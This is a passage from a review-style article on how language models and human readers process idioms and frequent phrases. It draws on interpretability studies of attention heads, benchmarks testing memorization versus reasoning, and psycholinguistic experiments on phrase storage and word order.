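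These paths pass on two meanings that are already present at the idiom's tokens. Each path carries some of both meanings, so the paths are not the two routes of a dual-route theory. Whether the model has separate routes depends more on the earlier layers, where the figurative meaning first appears.

### When the context is literal

The researchers also placed a sentence before the idiom to make one meaning more likely. "His breath rattled after every step" favors the figurative meaning of "kick the bucket", and "The vending machine ate his coins" favors the literal one. They kept only cases where the context shifted the scores in the expected direction, then repeated the knockouts. The table shows the largest changes they reported from removing early layers.

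| Output removed | Context | Figurative score | Literal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Figurative | −0.62 | +0.66 |
| MLP | Literal | −0.33 | +0.09 |
| Attention | Figurative | −0.33 | +0.48 |
| Attention | Literal | −0.32 | +0.16 |

Even after the sentence about the vending machine, removing the early layers makes figurative continuations less likely, so these layers still contribute to the figurative meaning. The MLPs contribute about half as much as they do in a figurative context. This may be partly because the figurative score starts lower in a literal context and cannot fall as far. For attention, the drop in the figurative score was almost the same in both contexts.

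Oh and colleagues tested when context affects the model's interpretation of an idiom by changing the contextual information available to the idiom's tokens. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The better the current token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of the earlier token's value the head copies. The researchers kept the idiom's queries but replaced the keys and values with those from the sentence with the opposite context. This changed the model's interpretation from layer 0 on when the original context was figurative, but mainly in layers 2 to 6 when it was literal.

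This may explain why a literal context weakens figurative retrieval without stopping it. The words "kick the bucket" are enough to start retrieval in layers 0 and 1, before the model has made much use of the context about the vending machine. Attention in the following layers brings in more of that context and strengthens the literal meaning. When the researchers removed attention from layers 3 to 7 in literal contexts, the figurative score rose and the literal score fell.

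Removing early layers favors the literal meaning, while removing later ones can favor the figurative meaning. But attention in the later layers seems to bring in information from the context, whatever the idiom's words mean, so this apparent double dissociation doesn't establish a separate route for literal meanings. To show such a route, researchers would need to find components that also matter for "kick the bucket" when no context comes before it.

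*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that two much larger models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also tend to interpret idioms figuratively when there is no context. This preference is consistent with early retrieval of the figurative meaning, but it could also have other causes.

### Tracing eight idioms through Gemma

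*Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) examines which attention heads link the words of an idiom to one another. The study used Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters and eight attention heads per layer. Gomes measured how close the idiom's vector came to that of a sentence with the same meaning, whereas Oh and colleagues measured the model's next word.

Gomes compared idioms with sentences of the same meaning, such as "That was a piece of cake" with "That was easy". Gomes also made altered sentences such as "That was a slice of cake", which have nearly the same literal meaning but are not idioms. Gomes measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. By layer 4, the vector at the last word of the idiom had a similarity of about 0.6 to the vector for "That was easy", while the altered sentences stayed below about 0.45.

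Gomes then looked for the circuit responsible, the smallest set of connections that preserves this similarity. The search started with the whole model up to layer 4 or 5 and worked backwards toward the input. At each connection, Gomes replaced the activation from "a piece of cake" with the one from "a slice of cake" and measured the change in similarity to "That was easy". If the change was below a threshold, Gomes left the replacement in place and dropped the connection from the circuit, and otherwise restored the original activation and kept the connection. Gomes repeated this with other substitutions, such as "chunk" for "piece" and "pie" for "cake", and combined the resulting circuits.

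Tokens exchanged the important information mostly in layers 0 to 2. The figurative meaning emerged at about layers 3 to 5, after further processing at the last word. Gomes calls the heads that recurred across idioms "idiom heads". The table shows the four clearest and how much cosine similarity dropped, in hundredths, when Gomes replaced each head's contribution. A dash means the head's effect was no larger than 0.01.

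| Idiom | Layer 1, head 2 | Layer 1, head 3 | Layer 1, head 5 | Layer 2, head 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kicked the bucket | – | 5 | 14 | 20 |
| a piece of cake | – | – | 15 | – |
| hit the sack | – | 2 | – | 15 |
| rocket science | 3 | – | 2 | – |
| missed the boat | 3 | – | – | 9 |
| pulling your leg | 3 | 3 | – | 11 |
| under the weather | 16 | – | – | 14 |
| faced the music | – | 9 | – | 9 |

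Head 0 of layer 2 contributes to six of the eight idioms, but no head contributes to all eight. "Rocket science" barely depends on any of the four heads.

Gomes chose the thresholds separately for each altered sentence, which involved some judgment. The method also identifies only components that support or oppose the figurative meaning. It does not show whether the same heads help with ordinary phrases, and Gomes expects heads to have several functions because each layer has so few heads.

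### How one head can serve many idioms

If the same head contributes to "kicked the bucket" and "missed the boat", it might respond to some property that all idioms share. Gomes tested this by comparing the head's queries and keys. Roughly speaking, the share of attention that "bucket" gives to "kicked" is

e^(query of "bucket" · key of "kicked") / sum of the same expression over all the tokens that "bucket" can attend to,

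where the dot stands for the dot product, which is large when two long vectors point in similar directions. A head that detected idioms in general would give "bucket" and "boat" similar queries, and "kicked" and "missed" similar keys. "Bucket" would then match "missed" about as well as it matches "kicked".

The table gives the dot products for head 0 of layer 2, with each pair of words in the frame "He ___ the ___". For the last two columns, Gomes replaced one word of the idiom with words of similar meaning and averaged the results.

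| Query from | "kicked" | "hit" | "missed" | "faced" | Idiom with noun replaced | Idiom with verb replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bucket" | 72 | 50 | 10 | 22 | 66 | 28 |
| "sack" | 14 | 81 | 25 | 44 | 50 | 34 |
| "boat" | 18 | 6 | 70 | 8 | 30 | 29 |
| "music" | 8 | 40 | 0 | 81 | −3 | 27 |

Each noun matches the verb from its own idiom best, usually by a wide margin. The dot product of "boat" and "missed" is 70, while that of "boat" and "kicked" is only 18. Attention depends exponentially on the dot product, so even moderate differences can have a large effect. Gomes concludes that the words of each idiom share their own direction, and that there is no "idiom direction" common to all idioms.

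A shared head can therefore hold knowledge about particular idioms. In this model, a head's queries and keys are vectors of 256 numbers, which leaves room for many directions. Training can adjust the head's weights so that the query of "bucket" lines up with the key of "kicked" in one direction, and the query of "boat" lines up with the key of "missed" in another. The head always compares queries with keys and copies information from the best match, and its weights determine which words match.

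The small past-tense network from 1986 similarly used one set of connections for both a rule and an exception. In that sense the head combines a general procedure with memory for particular items, so it needs no separate list of idioms. MLPs must still supply much of the meaning, because linking "kicked" with "bucket" does not by itself produce the idea of dying.

The head sometimes also matches words similar to those in the idiom. When Gomes replaced "bucket" with "buckets" or "pail", the average score with "kicked" was still 66, although "kicked the pail" is not an idiom. By contrast, "musical" and "songs" scored −3 with "faced". The model probably needs several heads to tell "kicked the bucket" from "kicked the pail". The table covers only four idioms and one head. It includes no familiar literal pairs, such as "opened" and "door", so the head may link words that often occur together,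 whether or not they form an idiom.

Small words can also influence the match. "The" contributes little figurative meaning, but changing "kicked the bucket" to "kicked a bucket" or "kicked this bucket" affects how strongly "bucket" attends to "kicked". Gomes calls this "augmented reception". Early layers change the vector at a token, which changes how later heads match it with other tokens. A model can therefore take the arrangement of the words into account without storing the idiom as a single unit.

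### Comparison with human readers

Dankers and colleagues wrote that they did not expect transformers to process idioms as people do, and several important differences between the two remain in later studies. The results can still be compared with theories of human idiom processing, because those theories concern when an idiom's literal and figurative meanings are each available.

The model most closely matches the hybrid accounts, in which people retrieve the figurative meaning while also analyzing the words. Its figurative retrieval begins in layers 0 and 1, even when the context is literal, which differs from the idiom list hypothesis that people work through a literal interpretation and reject it before searching for an idiom. The literal meaning also continues to affect the next word, whereas the direct access account allows people to skip that meaning. According to *The processing of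 familiar English L2 phrasal verbs*, the hybrid view is now the more widely accepted account of how people process figurative language.

The match results partly from how transformers work. The vectors for "kick" and "bucket" enter the model with information about those words, and each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing what was there. Some literal information would therefore probably survive however the model retrieved the idiom. Experimenters have to establish separately whether literal meanings remain active in people.

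Gomes also found something like the configuration hypothesis's recognition point, where a reader has seen enough words to identify the idiom. Almost all the processing Gomes found in Gemma took place at the idiom's last word. The only exception among the eight idioms was one head that acted at "of" in "a piece of cake". Gomes suggests that processing idioms at the last word saves computation, since "a piece of" might not lead to "cake".

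A simpler explanation is that the model processes text from left to right. The vector at "piece" can contain information about earlier words but not about "cake". The model has the whole idiom only at "cake", so processing it there need not reflect a strategy of waiting. Gomes also measured the figurative meaning only at the last word, and could detect earlier processing only if it affected that word's vector. The idioms were also short, and a beginning such as "He kicked the" could continue in many ways, so a person or a model has little basis for recognizing the idiom before "bucket".

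Longer idioms give a different result. When GPT-2 predicts "molehill" after "make a mountain out of a", it must have identified the phrase before its last word. People likewise recognize predictable idioms before the end and unpredictable ones only when they are complete. The two studies are consistent with models doing the same, but Haviv and colleagues tested whether the model could predict the next word, while Gomes tested whether it represented the figurative meaning.

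In *(Don't) Take This Literally*, Pagliai warns against treating correlations between human and model ratings, on their own, as evidence of shared mechanisms. The study compared people's ratings of dialogues containing 16 Italian idioms with ratings from GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini. In each dialogue, a literal continuation followed the idiom. For example, one speaker used the Italian idiom for "take by hand" and then recommended a firm grip. The correlations between people and models were 0.62 to 0.73 when the context was literal. They fell to between 0.44 and 0.62 when the continuation played on a figurative meaning, and the models were less sensitive than people to differences between the idioms.

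A more direct comparison would test for the figurative meaning at every word of long, predictable idioms. If a model has a recognition point like the one proposed for people, its vector at the final "the" in "Ann let the cat out of the" should already resemble the vector for "Ann revealed the secret". If the resemblance appears only at "bag", the model can predict the end of an idiom before it retrieves its meaning.

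## Whether models recall idioms or work them out

The experiments on small models show where an idiom's figurative meaning appears, but not whether the model retrieved that meaning or inferred it from the words. A model that has never seen "paint a rosy picture" might guess that it means describing something optimistically, but nothing in the words "kick the bucket" suggests dying. Researchers have tried to distinguish recall from inference by asking larger models what idioms mean and varying how much the models can rely on memory, context and definitions.

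### Idioms that a model can complete

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, collected 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. They asked four models to choose each idiom's meaning from five options. Two of the wrong options resembled the idiom's wording, and the other two resembled its true meaning. Each question appeared three times with the options in a different order, and a model had to answer correctly all three times.

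To decide whether a model had memorized an idiom, the researchers removed the last word and asked the model to supply it, as in "every cloud has a silver" followed by "lining". Like Haviv and colleagues, they excluded short idioms and those with easily guessed endings. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 passed if they supplied the word in at least one of five attempts. The two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Aya-Expanse-32B, passed if the start of the correct word was among the five most probable tokens. The table gives the percentage of meanings that two of the models chose correctly.

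| Language | GPT-4o, memorized | GPT-4o, not memorized | Qwen2.5-32B, memorized | Qwen2.5-32B, not memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.4 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 77.6 |
| German | 92.2 | 85.6 | 83.0 | 70.1 |
| Chinese | 93.4 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 87.8 |
| Korean | 83.3 | 72.9 | 62.2 | 51.2 |
| Arabic | 81.0 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 66.7 |
| Turkish | 85.9 | 72.4 | 54.4 | 44.4 |

All four models did better on memorized idioms in every language. GPT-4o's gain was largest in Turkish, at 13.5 points. Part of the advantage may come from frequency, since training data will contain more uses and explanations of common idioms. The researchers compared equal numbers of memorized and unmemorized idioms but did not match them for frequency.

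GPT-4o also chose the right meaning for most of the idioms it could not complete. It may have worked some of them out, but it could also have stored their meanings without the exact wording. GPT-4o completed only 67% of the English idioms in the memorization test, the lowest rate of the four models, yet it had the highest overall accuracy on English meanings, 91%. The easier criterion for the open models explains some of this contrast. But DeepSeek-V3, which was tested with the same criterion as GPT-4o, also completed more English idioms than GPT-4o and chose slightly fewer correct meanings.

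### Scores that models give themselves

Kim and colleagues then asked each model to rate, from 1 to 5, how far an idiom's meaning can be inferred from its words. They call this compositionality, and it is close to what researchers who study how people process idioms call decomposability. GPT-4o gave an average of 2.69 to the English idioms it had answered correctly and 2.09 to those it had got wrong. Every model gave higher average ratings to the idioms it had answered correctly, in every language, though the gap was much smaller for Aya-Expanse in Turkish (3.12 against 3.07). The researchers concluded that models combine memory with reasoning from an idiom's parts.

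The ratings are weak evidence for the second half of that conclusion, because the rating prompt included the idiom's correct meaning. A model that has read the meaning of "paint a rosy picture" can easily connect "rosy" with optimism, even if it did not do so when it answered the question. *A Survey of Idiom Datasets for Psycholinguistic and Computational Research* (2025) describes the same problem with people's ratings of how transparent an idiom is.

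It is also doubtful that a model's ratings reveal how the model itself processes language. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's preference directly as

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

and also asked the model which sentence was better. Both methods gave mostly correct answers, but they agreed with each other only weakly. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random start. So the answers seem to reflect general knowledge about language more than any special access to the model's own workings. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cautions that this rests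 on null results, and a failure to find introspection does not prove that there is none. But Kim and colleagues' argument needs the ratings to track what a model did, and nothing in their experiment establishes that.

Invented idioms test language models on phrases they could not have memorized in training. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) made up ten expressions, such as "to wink at Pringles", and defined them in the prompt. The models correctly interpreted new uses of all ten. They had to adapt a meaning they had just read to a new sentence, rather than infer one from words like "wink" and "Pringles".

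### Choosing between literal and figurative meanings

Context can suggest the meaning of an unfamiliar idiom or show whether a familiar one is literal or figurative. Kim and colleagues tested the first of these by adding an example sentence to each question. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71% to 91% in Turkish and from 92% to 95% in English. These gains may not depend on the idiom's own words, because the surrounding sentence often reveals what an unknown phrase means.

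*Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) introduces a dataset in which the literal and idiomatic uses of an expression have the same form and only the context differs. For example, "against the grain" can describe how someone sands wood or how a decision feels to someone who dislikes it. In many older datasets, literal uses also change the form of the phrase, as in "kicked the tin bucket", so a model can succeed by noticing the change. DICE contains 402 expressions in 2,066 sentences, half of which use the expression literally. GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences, and experts in linguistics checked them.

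The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-4o, several sizes of Llama and Google's Flan-T5. They reported overall accuracy and a strict score, which gave credit for an expression only if the model correctly classified every sentence containing it, both literal and idiomatic. GPT-4o had an overall accuracy of 84% but a strict score of 49%, and Llama 3.1 405B had 88% and 60%. The researchers took the gap as a sign that models rely on shallow cues instead of context.

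Much of the drop would occur even if errors were random, though. Each expression has about five sentences on average, so a model with 88% accuracy that made its errors at random would get all five right for about 53% (0.88⁵) of the expressions. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 42%. Both models did a little better than that. Llama 2 70B shows a clearer problem. It got all the figurative sentences right for 93% of the expressions but all the literal ones right for only 25%. GPT-4o showed no such imbalance.

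As an expression became more frequent, models tended to get better at recognizing its literal uses but worse at recognizing its figurative ones, so memory for common idioms did not uniformly improve performance. The researchers suggest that models see common expressions in both senses during training and default to the literal one, but they did not test this.

*Stands to Reason* (Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues, 2025) used DICE to test models that DeepSeek had trained to write out their reasoning before answering. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reasoning raised the score from 0.80 to 0.86 for a model with 14 billion parameters and from 0.82 to 0.86 for one with 70 billion, but made no real difference at 32 billion. The researchers also examined 15 apparent errors by each of these three models. They judged six or seven of each model's 15 to be acceptable answers to mislabeled or ambiguous sentences,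 so these larger models are probably more accurate than their scores suggest.

The researchers also distinguish knowing an idiom from using it. The larger models usually defined the expression accurately even when they chose the wrong sense. A model with 7 billion parameters often could not define it, so the researchers supplied definitions written by a larger model. The definitions raised its score for judging whether a paraphrase was correct from 0.81 to 0.86, but its score on DICE stayed at 0.46. A model that can retrieve the figurative meaning must also be able to tell whether that meaning applies.

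### Tests with and without definitions

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* presents MIDI, a benchmark of 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. In its "memorization" test, a model sees only the idiom and picks its figurative meaning from four options. In the "reasoning" test, the model also receives an English definition and a sentence or dialogue that uses the idiom. In two further conditions, the model must determine what the phrase means in a figurative or a literal context, without a definition. The table gives accuracy in percent for the two proprietary models and the best open one.

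| Model | Idiom alone | Context and definition | Figurative context | Literal context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.3 | 96.4 | 91 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.0 | 98.0 | 96 | 51 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 78.9 | 93.9 | 85 | 52 |

Some weaker models gained far more from the extra information. Llama-3.3 70B went from 51% to 85%. But a model that has the definition needs to do little more than match it to the right option, so the "reasoning" test hardly requires it to work out the idiom. The difference between the first two columns mostly measures how many meanings a model has not memorized.

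In the last two columns, even the strongest models got only about half the literal uses right, because they tended to choose the figurative meaning regardless of context. Native speakers of nine of the languages answered 94% of a sample of the questions correctly, while the better proprietary model for each language averaged 81%. Some of the literal options fit the dialogues better than the sentences, which may have lowered the models' scores, but the native speakers had the same options. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the newest models in any of these tests, but OpenAI and Google have since released stronger ones, which may handle literal uses better.

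The MIDI researchers also looked for memorization and reasoning inside two small models, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-3 4B. At a given layer, they computed

r = average vector over reasoning prompts − average vector over memorization prompts,

and added a tenth of r to the model's vectors to favor reasoning, or subtracted it to favor memory. Both changes improved accuracy, by less than one percentage point on average. The researchers concluded that the two abilities are "not cleanly separable". However, they picked the best layer separately for every language and task, and the best of many attempts will often show a small gain by chance. The experiment therefore says little about whether the abilities are separate.

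### Measuring decomposability by masking words

Instead of asking a model for its opinion of an idiom, researchers can measure how much each word matters to the model's representation. In their 2026 study of decomposability, Mi and colleagues did this with several versions of BERT, which reads a whole sentence at once and can process sentences with words blanked out. They took a sentence containing an idiom and a paraphrase that replaces the idiom with its meaning, and turned each into a single vector. Then they masked the idiom's words one at a time. The contribution of word j is

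Δⱼ = | similarity(sentence, paraphrase) − similarity(sentence with word j masked, paraphrase) |.

In the version that best matched human ratings, an idiom's decomposability is the sum of these contributions. For example, one sentence begins "The rule of thumb for working out maximum heart rate", and its paraphrase replaces "rule of thumb" with "general principle". Masking "rule" changes the similarity by 0.0774, "of" by 0.0663 and "thumb" by 0.0666, for a total of 0.2103. For "food for thought" in another sentence, the changes are 0.0082, 0.0105 and 0.0137, for a total of 0.0324.

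The example shows some problems with the measure. Mi and colleagues introduce "rule of thumb" as the less decomposable of the two idioms, yet it scores more than six times as high. The word "of" counts for almost as much as "thumb", although it hardly contributes to the meaning "principle". The second sentence is also longer (30 words against 18), so masking one word may simply affect it less. Because the formula ignores the direction of the change, a word adds to the score even if masking it brings the sentence closer to the paraphrase. This could easily happen with "bucket" in "kick the bucket", where the literal noun interferes with the meaning "die".

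Vector similarity may also be a poor guide to idiomatic meaning in general. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) compared phrases such as "eager beaver" with a true synonym, "hardworking person", and a word-by-word imitation, "impatient rodent". It found that the models' vectors depended heavily on the individual words and did not represent the idiomatic meaning accurately.

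Unsurprisingly, then, the scores matched human ratings only weakly. Across 90 idioms, the best correlation was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Mi and colleagues tried many combinations of model, layer and formula, so the best result probably overstates the match a little.

They next tested the decomposition hypothesis's claim that decomposable idioms are more flexible. They counted how often each idiom occurs in its basic form, in the passive, with an added adjective or adverb, or as a noun phrase ("the breaking of his heart"), and calculated

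flexibility = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of occurrences in each form. An idiom that only ever takes one form scores 0. "Break somebody's heart" takes its basic form 75% of the time and scores 0.77 with natural logarithms.

The correlations between decomposability and flexibility were mostly near zero or negative, and the strongest was −0.16. The negative link was clearest for prepositional idioms such as "in a nutshell", which have no verb and so cannot become passive whatever their words mean. For idioms built around a verb, which the hypothesis mainly concerns, the correlation was −0.02. People's ratings of decomposability did not predict flexibility either, and this is stronger evidence against the hypothesis because it does not depend on the masking measure.

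### What predicts the learning of idioms

Mi and colleagues also followed idioms through the training of two seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and OLMo-3. At 100 points in training, they measured how similarly the model represented each idiom sentence and its paraphrase. They then related this similarity to the idiom's decomposability, its surprisal and how often it appeared in the training text.

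Sentences came closer to their paraphrases when the idiom was more decomposable, more common or more predictable. All three effects weakened during training, and the effect of decomposability weakened the most. One interpretation is that a model relies on the individual words at first, and less so as it is trained on more examples of the phrase. This resembles the hybrid account of human readers, in which the individual words matter most for unfamiliar idioms.

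The effects are tiny, however. Similarity was above 0.9 in almost every case, because a sentence and its paraphrase share most of their words, and a one-standard-deviation difference in decomposability changed it by only 0.01. The decomposability scores also came from BERT, not from the OLMo models. Mi and colleagues conclude that surprisal and decomposability drive idiom learning while frequency alone explains little. But their regression does not support ranking surprisal above frequency, because the effect of frequency weakened slightly more during training than the effect of surprisal did (0.0008 against 0.0007 on the same scale).

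### A continuum of phrases

If some phrases were idioms that a model retrieves and all others were phrases that it computes, one might expect idioms to stand apart from the rest of the language. Socolof, Cheung and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Idioms*, looked for such a gap using two measures. Conventionality is how close a word's vector in a phrase lies to its average vector elsewhere, so "boat" in "rock the boat" should score low. Contingency is how much more often the words occur together than their separate probabilities would suggest:

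contingency = log [ P(rock the boat) / (P(rock) × P(the) × P(boat)) ],

with every probability taken in the context of the surrounding text.

The researchers compared phrases that linguists have called idioms with ordinary phrases that have the same structure and share one of their words. As expected, the idioms were on average less conventional (their words had more unusual meanings) and more contingent (their words were more closely tied to each other). But the two properties were almost uncorrelated across phrases (−0.04), and every combination occurred. The words in "red tape" have unusual meanings and are closely tied, those in "rise and fall" are closely tied but have their normal meanings, and those in "cold feet" have unusual meanings but are more loosely tied. The researchers saw no clear break between idioms and other phrases in a plot, but they did not test for clusters statistically.

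They concluded that idioms need no special mechanism, and explained them by two general ones. One lets context change what a word means, and the other stores phrases for reuse, whether or not their meanings are unusual. Because the explanation relies on two mechanisms, it is not an argument for a single system.

Two distinct mechanisms can produce a continuum of phrases if both can contribute to the same phrase. Suppose a model processes every phrase both by retrieving it and by combining its words, and retrieval is stronger for words that occur together more often. The meaning of "eat peas" would then come almost entirely from combination. For "rise and fall" the two mechanisms would give the same meaning, and for "red tape" only retrieval would give the right one. Other phrases would fill the range between these cases. Pinker's account of the past tense similarly pairs a graded memory for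 irregular verbs with a rule that is not graded. A single network that learns every phrase through the same connections would also produce a continuum, so the continuum cannot show which theory is correct.

The continuum counts against theories in which phrases are sorted into kinds before they are processed. An idiom list either contains "cold feet" or doesn't, and under the decomposition hypothesis each idiom is either retrieved or computed, but neither theory provides a natural point at which to divide the continuum.

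## Frequent phrases with regular meanings

Phrases such as "I don't know" and "salt and pepper" are as familiar as many idioms, but anyone who knows the words can work out what the phrases mean. Theories differ on whether people store these phrases, as they store the meanings of idioms, or build them each time.

### What the theories predict

If memory and rules divide the work strictly, people don't need to store anything they can compute. Words-and-rules theory comes close to this view, though it allows people to store some very common regular forms, only as exceptions. Morgan and Levy (2016) explain in *Abstract knowledge versus direct experience in processing of binomial expressions* that part of the theory's appeal is that one general rule takes up less memory than all the forms it can produce. This argument is even stronger for phrases, because people encounter far more different phrases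 than words.

Usage-based theories, developed by linguists such as Joan Bybee and Adele Goldberg, predict that people store the words and phrases they encounter often enough, whether or not these are regular. In many versions, people remember particular words and phrases they have heard and generalize from them at several levels at once, so a rule is a summary of many stored examples. Bybee and Goldberg have also argued that storage comes before irregularity, because a phrase can develop its own meaning or pronunciation only if people already remember it as a phrase.

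The finding that people process recurrent phrases faster than comparable new ones has wide support. But Carrol and Conklin note that researchers mean different things when they call such phrases "holistic". A stored phrase could be a single block or an entry that links ordinary words, like the superlemma proposed for idioms.

### Evidence from speech

In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) review two findings that support the idea that people store frequent phrases whole. In one, from 1999, Bybee and Joanne Scheibman showed that speakers shorten and blur "don't" more in common phrases such as "I don't know" than in rarer ones such as "I don't go". This would be hard to explain if speakers retrieved the same "don't" every time and added the other words.

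The second finding comes from a 2009 experiment by Vsevolod Kapatsinski and colleagues, in which listeners responded as soon as they heard "up". They were faster when "up" was part of a moderately common phrase than when the phrase was rare, presumably because the verb before it helped them expect it. In very common phrases they were slower. This makes sense if listeners recognize a very common phrase as a unit and then have to find "up" inside it, but it is surprising if they always identify the words one by one. Blurred pronunciation could also slow them down, so the explanation depends on ruling that out.

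Morgan and Levy argue that speakers may blur "I don't know" because not knowing something is common and the idea is therefore predictable, whether or not they have stored the phrase. The same problem affects any comparison between phrases that describe different events.

### Word order in pairs

Pairs such as "bread and butter", which linguists call binomials, avoid this problem because "butter and bread" has the same words, grammar and meaning. People prefer one order for many binomials. This preference could come from general tendencies, such as putting the shorter or more common word first, or from having heard one order more often. The two sources sometimes conflict. For example, English speakers tend to mention men before women, but they say "ladies and gentlemen".

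Morgan and Levy estimated the general tendencies with a statistical model that combines seven of them. It predicted the usual order for 71% of 42 common pairs. They measured people's experience of each pair by its relative frequency,

count(A and B) / [count(A and B) + count(B and A)].

They also invented 42 pairs, such as "bishops and seamstresses", that do not occur in either order in a collection of nearly 500 billion words.

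In the first experiment, 75 people chose the order that sounded more natural. The general tendencies influenced their choices for both new and common pairs, but for common pairs relative frequency was the better predictor. In the second experiment, 400 people read sentences one word at a time. The researchers added up the reading times for the pair and the next three words, so the totals for both orders covered the same words. People read new pairs faster when the order followed the general tendencies. For common pairs, only relative frequency had a significant effect.

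Morgan and Levy concluded that people compute the order of new pairs and rely mostly on memory for common ones, with a gradual shift in between. The experiments tested only the two extremes, so the gradual shift is a proposal. General tendencies mattered significantly less for common pairs in the reading times, but the other task showed no significant difference.

The results show that people remember facts about individual pairs, but those facts could take several forms. Morgan and Levy acknowledge that words-and-rules theory might be able to explain an effect of phrase frequency if people use earlier words to process later ones. A reader who has learned to expect "butter" after "bread and" would read the usual order faster without having stored the whole phrase. The order of "ladies and gentlemen" is also a small irregularity, which people could store even under a strict division.

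### Word order in language models

Language models seem to rely on experience even more than people do. *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences* (Houghton, Sagae and Morgan, 2025) studied English word pairs and found that the models' preferences for which word came first depended mainly on the order observed in text, even in tasks where people show general preferences.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, asked how closely models match the strength of these preferences. They took 75 pairs of concepts in eight languages and compared the relative frequency of each order in web text with the preferences of six open models. A model's preference is

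p = 1 / (1 + e^−(log P(A and B) − log P(B and A))),

so p is 0.9 if the model considers "men and women" nine times as probable as "women and men".

The models usually preferred the more common order, especially when one order dominated, but they matched the strength of the preference less well. In Indonesian and Turkish, for example, many predictions favored the right order too strongly or too weakly. The close match in Chinese and Japanese is partly due to pairs that almost always occur in one order, so a model can do well on them just by choosing that order.

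A probe could partly recover the strength of the preference from the vectors of one model, Qwen3-4B. At layer 14, its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the strength in web text. The researchers then used the probe to find a direction and shifted the vectors along it. This weakened the model's preference for whichever order it favored. In Turkish, for example, the model favored the equivalent of "women and men", and the shift made the other order more probable. However, they report that the opposite shift also weakened preferences, whereas it should have strengthened them if the direction simply represented strength. A general disturbance of the model might explain part of the effect.

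### Comparing frequent phrases with idioms

If people retrieve frequent phrases as they retrieve idioms, they should read both equally fast. *Are Frequent Phrases Directly Retrieved like Idioms?* (Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 48 sets of three phrases that share a verb, such as "spill the beans", "spill the milk" and "spill the rice". In each set, the first two phrases were about equally common, and the nouns were similar in length and frequency. Ninety people read a context sentence and then a sentence containing one of the phrases, word by word.

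Reading times for the noun did not differ significantly between idioms and frequent phrases (p = 0.85). People read the nouns of infrequent phrases more slowly than those of idioms (p = 0.03) or frequent phrases (p = 0.047), but the differences were small.

The researchers consider this consistent with direct retrieval of both idioms and frequent phrases. They also suggest that readers might process both quickly because both resemble many stored examples. Predictability could also explain the result, because each phrase had its own context sentence. "Kicked the ball" may be easier to predict after "It was the first match for Finn" than "kicked the sister" is after the sentence about a lost temper.

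Rambelli and colleagues then measured the surprisal of the same nouns in eight language models. The table gives the medians for six of them.

| Model | Idiom | Frequent phrase | Infrequent phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5.4 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.4 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| TinyLSTM | 11.8 | 11.7 | 14.1 |
| GRNN | 12.0 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| BERT | 21.6 | 20.1 | 21.5 |
| T5 | 18.5 | 17.1 | 20.1 |

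Only GPT-2 small and TinyLSTM, a small network that reads words in sequence, showed the human pattern. Their surprisal did not differ significantly between idioms and frequent phrases, but it was higher for infrequent phrases. Idioms were significantly more predictable than frequent phrases for the three larger versions of GPT-2, while the reverse was true for GRNN, another sequential network. BERT did not distinguish the three kinds of phrase.

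No model's surprisal correlated with human reading times for individual items, not even in the two models that matched the averages. Low surprisal is also weak evidence that a model has stored a phrase. A model could assign low surprisal to "milk" after "spill the" because it has learned that people spill liquids.

### What happens to "up" in common phrases

To look for stored phrases more directly, Houghton and colleagues examined the vectors inside models at the word "up". They compared OLMo-3 7B, a large language model, with three smaller models they had trained on 150 million tokens. They also tested Whisper-small, a speech recognition model.

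They first trained a probe to distinguish "up" as a preposition from other words in the same sentences, leaving out any "up" that belonged to a phrase such as "pick up". They then applied the probe to verb-plus-"up" phrases, 4,081 of them for OLMo-3 and 1,039 for the smaller models. For each phrase, the probe gave a score,

log [p / (1 − p)],

where p is the probability it assigns to the vector being "up". A lower score means that the vector looks less like the preposition. The researchers expected lower scores in common phrases, and also in phrases where the verb makes "up" predictable. They measured predictability as

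log [count(verb followed by "up") / count(verb not followed by "up")].

A low score might only reflect a change of meaning, since "up" in "give up" has little to do with direction. The researchers therefore trained a second probe that also had to recognize "up" inside words such as "cup" and "puppy". The table shows how much the score at the last layer changed when (log) frequency or predictability increased by one standard deviation, with the other held constant.

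| Model | Frequency, first probe | Predictability, first probe | Frequency, second probe | Predictability, second probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 125 million parameters | −0.42 | −0.20 | −0.76 | −0.09 |
| Small, 350 million | −0.71 | −0.23 | −0.71 | −0.87 |
| Small, 1.3 billion | −0.74 | −0.14 | −0.84 | +0.14 |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | −1.00 | −2.72 | −0.84 | −2.00 |

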